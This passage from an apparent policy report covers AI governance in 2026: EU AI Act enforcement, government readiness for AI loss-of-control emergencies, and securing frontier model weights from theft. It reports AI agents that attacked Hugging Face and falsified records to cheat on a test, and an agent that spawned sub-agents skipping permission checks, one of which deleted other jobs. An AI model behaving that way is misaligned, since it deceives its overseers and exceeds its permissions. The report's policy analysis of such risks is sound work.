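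Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who will chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, thinks the gaps are much larger. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Warner replied that renaming AI does not address whether it is advancing faster than its safeguards (Gatz, 2026, *Warner Warns AI Risks ‘No Longer Theoretical’*).

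Warner made a more practical criticism in November, after a series of computer outages at large organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. He had spoken to experts at all three and concluded that the outages came from a rush to fix security flaws, not from rogue AI or a foreign attack. AI agents now find hundreds of possible flaws where organisations used to find one a week or one a month, and the rushed fixes knock systems offline. WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026) quotes him as saying that with a "rule-based system" in place, "we would have warned people".

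Warner proposes a law that would require companies to disclose AI risks. It would help with the informing stage of a response, where the 2026 record is poor, and it would apply to companies that never signed the accord, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a model. Warner's explanation of the outages relies on private conversations, so the outages are not yet strong evidence for his bill.

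### What the EU has done with its powers

The EU already has a law close to the blocking law that Anthropic asked for in June. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. Companies with the most advanced models must address the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical or biological incidents. The AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations and order a company to correct problems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also evaluate models before their release and restrict access to them, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

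It can also fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The percentage is the larger figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. If a developer expects a one-in-four chance of paying the full 3% for breaking the rules, its expected fine is 0.75% of turnover. That may look cheap to a company that thinks its next model will decide the AI race, but losing the European market would cost it much more.

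So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked some of the most advanced developers, among others, about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate a model itself.

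In November, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions, and no American agency has a comparable power written for frontier models. But four months is far too slow to contain an incident, and the companies' answers will be hard to check.

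The AI Office unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is its lead scientific adviser. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* also mentions new tools for complaints and whistleblowers. These may prove valuable, because an engineer inside a company can direct such a small team to the right document.

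In an open letter, civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers say that the strictest duties in the AI Act depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, and they want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

A Commission official has said that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with companies. That may be sensible for a new regulator with a small staff, but American pressure gives the Commission another reason to be gentle. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".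 Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, which gives the Commission until early February at the latest to show that it will go beyond asking companies to cooperate.

### Expertise, politics and reach

UK AISI and CAISI's staff are good evidence that government officials can understand AI, although many people distrust governments with it because they assume otherwise. The Fable decision suggests that the American problem is how little attention the government paid to the employees who could test the model. Giving CAISI as much money as UK AISI would help it test more models, but it would not have given its staff a say in June.

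Political interference is harder to dismiss. In February or early March 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In a statement reproduced in Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner Condemns Pentagon Pressure Campaign Targeting Anthropic*, Warner asked whether "careful analysis or political considerations" were driving such decisions. Burns lost his job about a month later, and the order against Fable followed in June. These events don't prove that the June order was political. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and it restored Anthropic's access within three weeks. But it never published reasons that would let an outsider rule out a political motive.

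Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge presents model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this pushes privacy, civil rights and consumer protection into the background. Officials have to keep some details secret, such as a working jailbreak, but they could still publish the standard they applied and let a court see the evidence.

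Lawmakers have looked for ways to protect CAISI from pressure. The House bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre and calls for a study of moving it out of NIST. Some members have discussed putting it in another department because the Commerce Department's main mission, economic growth, can conflict with safety. But another department would have its own priorities, and the president would still appoint its head.

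Governments are still the only candidates that can force an unwilling company to comply. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it. The accord covers only the six companies that chose to sign it.

That power stops at the border, however. The United States can regulate training by most leading developers, while the EU can mainly keep a finished model out of its own market. The EU can therefore do little about a model that is dangerous before it goes on sale, and neither government can order a Chinese laboratory to stop. Because of these limits, the Commission is seeking common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would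 take time.

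## How well would governments handle an AI emergency?

In an AI emergency, officials might have hours to understand a problem that was still growing, possibly in several countries at once, whereas they can spend months questioning a company about an incident that is over. No government has faced such an emergency yet, so the evidence comes from how governments handled other new or fast-moving dangers, and from a few recent studies and exercises about AI.

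### The uranium committee

The United States took more than two years to act fully on the warning that an atomic bomb might be possible. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt was dated 2 August 1939, but Roosevelt did not hear its contents until 11 October. An Advisory Committee on Uranium met ten days later. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, ran the National Bureau of Standards, which is now NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The committee's first grant, $6,000 for materials, did not arrive until February 1940.

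In June 1940 a new research body under the engineer Vannevar Bush took over the committee. Bush kept foreign-born scientists off it for security reasons, which excluded Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who knew the subject as well as anyone in the country. The order against Claude Fable 5 had a similar flaw, since it shut out Anthropic's foreign employees.

In July 1941 a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. Briggs locked its findings in his safe, and the British got no reply. Mark Oliphant, a physicist who had worked on the British study, discovered why when he flew to the United States in August. Roosevelt approved a larger programme in October, and Bush announced the full effort on 6 December 1941. The first bomb was tested 43 months later, and the project cost about $2 billion. The committee stage took more than a third of the time between the first meeting of Briggs's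 committee and the test.

Briggs's caution in 1939 was reasonable, because many physicists still thought a bomb would need tons of uranium. By the summer of 1941 he had much better evidence and did nothing with it. The episode fits the claim that governments act too late, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" very well, because the same government moved very fast once other people were in charge.

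### Covid-19

In 2020 the US government handled one part of the coronavirus emergency well and another, early testing, badly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test and began sending kits to state laboratories in early February. Within days, many laboratories found that one component gave unreliable results. The government had also declared an emergency, which let it authorise new tests quickly but required other laboratories to get federal permission before using tests they had developed themselves. Regulators relaxed that rule on 29 February. By then South Korea, which had found its first case at about the same time as the United States, had tested tens of thousands of people, while the CDC had tested a few hundred.

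Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme, began on 15 May with a budget of about $10 billion, which later grew to about $18 billion. It backed six vaccines that used three technologies, and paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, less than seven months after the launch. Its maker, Pfizer, had taken no development money from the programme but had a government order worth $1.95 billion.

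The CDC's mistake did so much damage because nearly everyone depended on a single test. With vaccines, the government paid several capable companies, so the effort could succeed even if some of them failed. It still did badly at getting people vaccinated, which it had to organise with the states. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than three million had received a first dose by then.

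Money and outside expertise would also help in an AI emergency, but seven months, though extremely fast for a vaccine, would be far too slow to stop a model that is spreading.

### Preparing for the wrong emergency

The official Covid-19 inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that planners failed to anticipate a disease spread by people without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues say this made the response ineffective. That is fair about the first months but too sweeping for the whole pandemic, since Britain was the first Western country to start a mass vaccination campaign.

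American planners made a similar mistake in the mid-2000s. The federal government drew up 15 national scenarios to work out what abilities the country needed, and 12 of them involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues say this skewed the resulting list of abilities towards terrorism and away from other threats, and that the scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

The UK's current system for assessing risks has a gap for AI. The national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those officials consider extremely unlikely. The public register lists AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a slow pressure on society, so it has no entry for a sudden AI emergency.

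### Networks built in a hurry

A government can partly make up for a poor plan if the right people already know each other. But Mengesha and colleagues interpret a Chatham House study of the 2007–08 financial crash, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19 as showing that officials and experts built their response networks only after each crisis had begun.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) finds that crisis-driven governance works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. It describes the response to the financial crisis as interventionist, the response to WannaCry as networked and the response to Covid-19 as improvised.

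WannaCry shows how both accounts can be true. In May 2017, this malicious program locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted dozens of English hospital trusts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had opened only months earlier, but it was competent and played a central part in the response. The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally, and when hospitals shut down their email, some staff used WhatsApp instead. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher, largely stopped the spread by registering a web address he had found in the program's code. Britain was very lucky, because he didn't know beforehand that this would work.

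In the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury had the experts but lacked the legal power to spend what it thought it needed. It asked Congress for $700 billion after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September. The House of Representatives rejected the first version of the law, and Congress passed a revised one on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman's collapse. That was very quick for a law of that size, but share prices had plunged after the House vote.

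To save time in an emergency, Chatham House recommends that governments write agreements and emergency powers in advance. American officials drafted a treaty amendment on HFCs, a group of gases used in refrigerators, years before it had political support, so negotiators could finish relatively quickly when that support came in 2016. An AI agreement would be harder to prepare years ahead, because AI models change much faster than refrigeration technology.

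### The year-2000 problem

Early preparation can succeed, although success is hard to prove. The Y2K problem arose because programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, which would have made many computers read 2000 as 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs range from about $300 billion to $600 billion. In the United States, President Clinton appointed a coordinator in 1998, and Congress passed a law that gave companies some legal protection when they shared information about faults and fixes.

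Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics conclude that much of the spending was wasteful, because countries such as Italy and Russia did far less and also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old computer systems and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. Both sides are probably partly right. Programmers did find and fix real faults, but nobody can know how many of those repairs mattered.

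It was also unusually easy to organise a response to the year-2000 problem. Everyone knew the deadline, engineers understood the fault, and the fault could not adapt to their fixes. An AI emergency would have none of these advantages. The law on sharing information is easier to copy, since AI developers have similar legal reasons not to disclose incidents.

### Rating governments against many scenarios

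Officials can't know which AI emergency will come, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest listing the things a government might have to do and asking how many different emergencies each would help with, rather than trying to pick the most likely emergency. Mengesha and colleagues tried this with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, the use of AI to seize or concentrate power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

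For each kind, the researchers chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm and whether a human had to approve the crucial action. They then looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations. This forces planners to consider unfamiliar cases instead of listing many versions of the same attack.

They then defined each government capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing computing power, and rated it against a scenario in five ways.

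| Rating | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does this emergency create a need for the capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | Three levels |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it do to others? | Three levels |

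A government can use different rules to score capabilities from the same ratings. A cautious government might want "no-regret" capabilities, which are applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. A capability that met all three conditions in 21 of 28 scenarios would score 0.75. A government worried only about the worst cases could count only those scenarios.

Coordination between institutions and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Coordination was nearly always useful, but it was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model where people were using it.

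In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable. If a government needs all 12 to work, and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the whole response has about a 28% chance of succeeding (0.9¹²). To raise that to 90%, each capability would have to work more than 99% of the time. Real failures are not independent, so the exact figures don't matter much, but a government with most of the necessary capabilities could still fail.

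Biological and cyber emergencies looked more manageable than loss of control or the concentration of power, because governments could draw on institutions that already deal with epidemics and hackers. The researchers put the gap between what an emergency required and what a government could improvise at 38% for biological crises, 36% for cyber crises, 62% for loss of control and 57% for the concentration of power.

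All of this is very weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself because it had no panel of experts. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, the team picked the more severe one, which probably makes governments look less prepared. The figure of 12 out of 13 is also the highest for any scenario, not an average. The team rated an imaginary, generally competent government, so the results don't directly measure how prepared the US or British government is. Mengesha and colleagues admit most of this and treat their ranking as tentative. The figures are mainly educated guesses at present, but the method could be quite useful if a government repeated it with a proper panel.

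*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) assessed the US government against three scenarios, including loss of control, and borrowed ideas from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. The criticism that earlier studies each examine one kind of threat in depth and ignore the rest is therefore a little unfair to this paper.

### What happened when officials practised

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied loss of control of AI for RAND, an American research organisation. Their report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments and companies had no common definition of loss of control, no agreed warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response. They also warned that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough to contain an AI system, especially one that has gained control of significant resources before anyone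 notices. They want governments to consider mandatory reporting and developers to rehearse their procedures.

The report came out a year before the attack on Hugging Face. California decided that the attack fell below its reporting threshold, which supports the point about thresholds.

RAND also ran four two-hour exercises in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers during an emergency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, robots, water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. When the story moved forward a week, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had spread around the world.

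The response players wanted depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for trouble around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks immediately. They could hardly do both, but they found some measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

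Participants thought the government's ability to shut down affected systems was poor. They had no plan for finding and tracking those systems, and did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Many noted that the people who best understood AI worked for private companies, so the government might need their help to analyse the attack.

Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places in the four exercises, and the last exercise was the only one played entirely by current or former officials. The players had no time to prepare, and in RAND's scenario the agents had already spread almost everywhere, which would defeat nearly any government. The exercises are therefore better evidence of what officials would lack than of whether they would fail. Smith and colleagues ran them in 2025, before the Super Intelligence Force existed, but the Force has not yet recommended how the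 government should respond to incidents.

### Fuses and escalation

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, where systems interact in ways nobody can keep up with, from adversarial loss of control, where an AI deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. For the containment stage of an accident, he recommends circuit-breakers that stop the process automatically and are quick to reset, an idea borrowed from stock exchanges. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when prices fall by 7%, and they did so four times in March 2020.

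Officials would need to respond to an adversarial system with increasingly harsh steps in a planned order. Gruetzemacher describes three classes of severity. In the mildest, officials would monitor more closely and isolate particular systems. In the next, they would cut off networks and computing power. In the worst, they might have to shut down power supplies and accept catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction. Responders would have to remove the threat before switching anything back on, or the emergency could start again.

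He acknowledges that a long power cut could itself kill enormous numbers of people, so he wants governments to strengthen food, medicine and electricity supplies first. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown if they needed one, and the preparations would also help in a storm or a war.

Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, arguing that a response should still work when both are poor. This is plausible for a circuit-breaker, because a false alarm does little harm, but much less plausible for turning off a country's electricity, which no sensible leader would do on a hunch. His two categories may also be hard to tell apart during an incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated and falsified some records, but mostly to cheat on a test. Someone would have had to choose between the two kinds of response before learning that.

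### Plans on paper

Most governments have made more progress on monitoring AI risks than on practising a response. The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries and found that 16 had reasonably stable arrangements for identifying and monitoring risks. About 40% had such arrangements for responding to incidents and recovering from them, and only 7 countries had them for sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders.

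The World Internet Conference gave no country an overall score. It relied on public information up to 31 August 2026, so it would have missed any secret plan, and it could easily have given credit for a bad plan. The Global Health Security Index, a similar exercise, is a reason for caution. In October 2019 it ranked 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics and put the United States first and Britain second. A few months later, both struggled with Covid-19 more than many countries ranked far below them.

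China has gone further than most countries in writing AI into its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides an emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. In September 2025, a national standards committee published guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

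This gives Chinese officials a structure they have already used for floods and epidemics. But Zhang and colleagues think the measures for reducing catastrophic risk in advance are underdeveloped. Existing rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers commit to safeguards beforehand.

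A clear chain of command also works only if people report bad news to their superiors. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a national system for hospitals to report unusual infections. But in January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. An engineer at a Chinese AI company might hesitate to report a runaway model for fear of similar treatment.

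### A model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a simple test for governments. If an unreleased model copied itself to computers rented from a cloud company, who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for responding, and what power could the government use to shut the machines down?

The developer would have the best chance of noticing the copy early, because it can see what leaves its own network. Even so, OpenAI took nine days in July to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. The cloud company might notice an odd payment or unusual use, but the copy would look like a paying customer, whose work the company would not normally inspect. If the copy attacked someone, the victim might be the first to know. The US government would most likely learn of it from one of these three.

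Reporting laws would help only a little in the first hours. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a copy of an AI system that had not yet harmed anyone might not count as an incident under the state's definition. The EU's code of practice allows two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to Zhang and colleagues. Mengesha and colleagues write that these laws were written assuming that whoever receives a report can trace the system, contain it and repair the damage. A state office may not be able to do any of this.

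The United States has not clearly settled which agency would lead the response to an AI emergency. A 2016 presidential directive gave the FBI the lead in pursuing whoever is behind a serious cyberattack, and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping victims. That division suits an attack by a human hacker, but here the cause would be a company's product, and the company would be a victim, a witness and possibly a suspect. CAISI's staff might understand the model best, and the Super Intelligence Force could bring everyone together, but neither can order a company to act. In practice the FBI would probably move first, because it has agents on duty around the clock and can reach a judge quickly.

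Several people could get the machines switched off. The speeds in the table are rough guesses.

| Who acts | What they would rely on | Speed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company | Its contract with the customer | Minutes to hours | It has to believe the warning and find every account involved |
| The FBI | A warrant or court order | Hours to days | A judge may ask what crime took place if no person intended one |
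| The president | Emergency powers in older laws | Unknown | Nobody has tested them on cloud computers |
| A foreign government | Its own laws | Hours to months | It has to agree that there is an emergency |

If the copy of the AI were in a single American data centre, the cloud company could suspend the account without any new law, as it can when a customer doesn't pay. If the company hesitated, the FBI could point to a precedent from April 2021, when a court allowed it to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned computers without asking each owner first. But that operation came about six weeks after Microsoft had publicly warned of the flaws the hackers had used.

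The case would be much harder if there were copies in several countries, or if officials couldn't tell which machines were affected. They would then have to choose between switching off too little and cutting off innocent customers, who might include hospitals. They might also have to persuade a rival government that the problem was an accident, not an attack. Chatham House recommends private channels between governments for this, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

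Britain would have similar trouble deciding who was in charge. Its Cabinet Office led a 2026 assessment of all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what AI emergencies would demand across departments. The Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 gives ministers a broad power to make temporary emergency regulations, though no government has ever used that power. Chinese officials could probably be the fastest to order a domestic cloud company to act, if they had been told about the emergency.

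Much of the American problem could be fixed cheaply. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution in advance for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts with developers, suppliers and allied regulators already work. A lead agency could start by calling every large cloud company on a Saturday night and timing how long each takes to find someone authorized to suspend an account.

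## Who can keep frontier models from being stolen?

A cloud company can switch off a runaway model once somebody finds the account it is using. A stolen model is harder to stop because the thief would run it on computers that nobody else can reach, perhaps in a country that refuses to help. The thief could also remove its safeguards, and the developer could never be sure of recovering every copy.

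A thief also avoids nearly all the cost of building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights needs only the model's architecture (the design of the network), which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. At the time, that computing power cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

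RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Neither leak seems to have required hacking. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's language model LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

The size of frontier models makes them somewhat harder to steal. Their weights fill terabytes, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves its network and look for large transfers. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes take 23 days to copy. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, at some loss of quality, would still need almost six days. But a limit helps only if someone is monitoring transfers and it covers every way of taking data out, including on a hard drive.

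### Five levels of security

The same RAND report provides the usual yardstick for this kind of security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. They then asked how feasible each method of attack was for each group. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists the number of distinct methods as 38. Each group has a matching security level, which a developer reaches when its defences would probably stop that group.

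| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for a few days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate working for months, or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency running an ordinary operation for about a year | Up to $10 million |
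| 5 | A top state agency treating the theft as a priority for years | Up to $1 billion |

The strongest attacker can therefore spend a million times as much as the weakest. Even level 5 does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for implementing that level, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

The levels are averages of expert opinion, since nobody attacked real companies to calibrate them. They also cover only theft, so a developer with a high rating could still be easy to sabotage.

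Attackers have also improved since 2024. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that AI had closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. Its cases included a group of Chinese undergraduates producing software attacks, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic knows only about the misuse it caught. But if it is right, a criminal gang can now attempt attacks that once required a state agency, and defences that met level 3 in 2024 may no longer do so.

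### Where the developers stand

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarises the company's account of how it protects its model weights. Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It acknowledges that they do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several unknown software flaws in one attack. It adds that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers too.

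Anthropic's admission about its own weakness is believable because a company gains little by exaggerating such a problem. Its statement about its rivals is less reliable because it can't inspect them. The report also lists ten controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting outgoing data. But the public version blacks out caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six, so readers can't tell which ones to rely on.

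Anthropic's scaling policy recommends roughly level 4 security for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic has not promised to reach that level alone, but it does promise to maintain its existing protections and fund ambitious security research.

Outside assessments broadly agree with the August report. On 4 December, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that neither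 was fully at level 3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The objection is reasonable, since an outsider could easily miss a control or overrate one. It matters for deciding whether a crime syndicate could get in, but much less for states, because Anthropic had already conceded that they could.

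The EU may know more, because some of the European Commission's questions to developers in August were about security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients and skipped some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. The public therefore cannot yet learn anything about a particular company from the requests, and any answers are still the companies' own claims.

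### What thieves and insiders have taken

The best-documented thefts have involved designs and outputs, not the weights of a leading model. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had copied material about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He kept this up for about a year, even though Google has one of the strongest security teams of any company.

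A more worrying but much vaguer case comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. It said in 2025 that officials and data-centre operators had told it about an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. TIME's *Exclusive Report* does not identify the company or the stolen property, which could be anything from source code to a whole model.

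Copying a model through its answers is far more common than stealing its weights. In this method, called distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, producing an imperfect imitation without needing the better model's weights. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

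Anthropic tries to prevent distillation by having a smaller model shorten and paraphrase some of the notes that Fable 5 writes between steps, which makes them less useful for training. It says this is not yet very robust against someone determined. It also expects successful defences to make stealing the weights more attractive, because copiers will have fewer easy alternatives.

Insiders need less skill than foreign hackers. In 2026, a few contractors at companies that label Anthropic's training data exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip. Anthropic shut the contractors out within 90 minutes. It says nobody took any weights, but it is the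 only source for that claim.

In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. According to rud.is, the company noticed only because of the damage. A thief would have avoided such visible damage, though other controls might have stopped an agent from sending the weights out.

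Storage is another weak point. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that model weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, although he expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

### Can a private company hold out against a state?

Aschenbrenner doubts that a start-up can keep out a determined state, and for now the evidence supports him. When it explained its new scaling policy, Anthropic cited RAND's conclusion that strong protection against states was not currently possible and would need help from the national security community. Much larger companies have also failed to keep attackers out. Google disclosed in 2010 that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, and Russian intelligence was reading the emails of senior Microsoft staff in late 2023.

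Despite these failures, a private company might still be able to keep its models from being stolen. Security experts blame the current security gap on cost, competition and too little government involvement, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. A company that raised $81.3 billion in a day can afford more guards and engineers. Competition is harder to solve, because a company that slows down to improve security may lose its lead.

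How long a company has to hold out also matters. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, a Chinese spy who needs two years to steal a frontier model may end up with something China has already matched. But a model that can do AI research would be worth stealing on the day it was finished, because the thief could use it to catch up.

Some of the necessary help can come only from a government. Intelligence agencies can watch foreign hackers and warn a company before an attack. They can check job applicants against secret files and give polygraph tests, which federal law bars most private employers from using. A government can also station armed guards, threaten another state with retaliation and press suppliers to prove that their parts are safe.

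Physical protection deserves more attention than it gets. Gladstone described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. China makes most or all of the supply of many critical parts, so it could delay repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic could not solve these problems through careful programming.

Developers know which employees need the weights and what normal traffic on their networks looks like. The engineers who wrote their software work for them and can change it within hours. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed strict controls on its systems while it fixed the flaws, and accepted that the controls would slow research. An agency working through a contractor could have spent weeks agreeing on the wording of an order to impose such controls.

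### The government's own record

The US government has failed to protect its own sensitive records, which weakens the case for trusting it to guard frontier models. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which held the files from federal background checks, announced that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. American officials blamed China. The files included questionnaires in which applicants for security clearances had listed their relatives, debts and past drug use.

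OPM's inspector general had criticised its security for years. In November 2014 he recommended that the agency consider shutting down systems that lacked valid security approval, but hackers had already broken in. The breach is a particular problem for proposals to have the government vet AI researchers, because vetting produces the same kind of files that the hackers stole.

The NSA's loss of its hacking tools is the closest precedent for a stolen model, since thieves copied a dangerous digital capability and others then used it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the tools in August 2016. One of them, EternalBlue, helped spread both WannaCry and NotPetya. NotPetya, a Russian attack in June 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw a month before EternalBlue became public, but many organisations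 hadn't installed it.

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Around the same time, investigators discovered that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had been taking secret material home for about two decades. Prosecutors said they had seized about 50 terabytes of data from him, which is probably many times the size of GPT-4's weights. They did not charge him with passing it to anyone.

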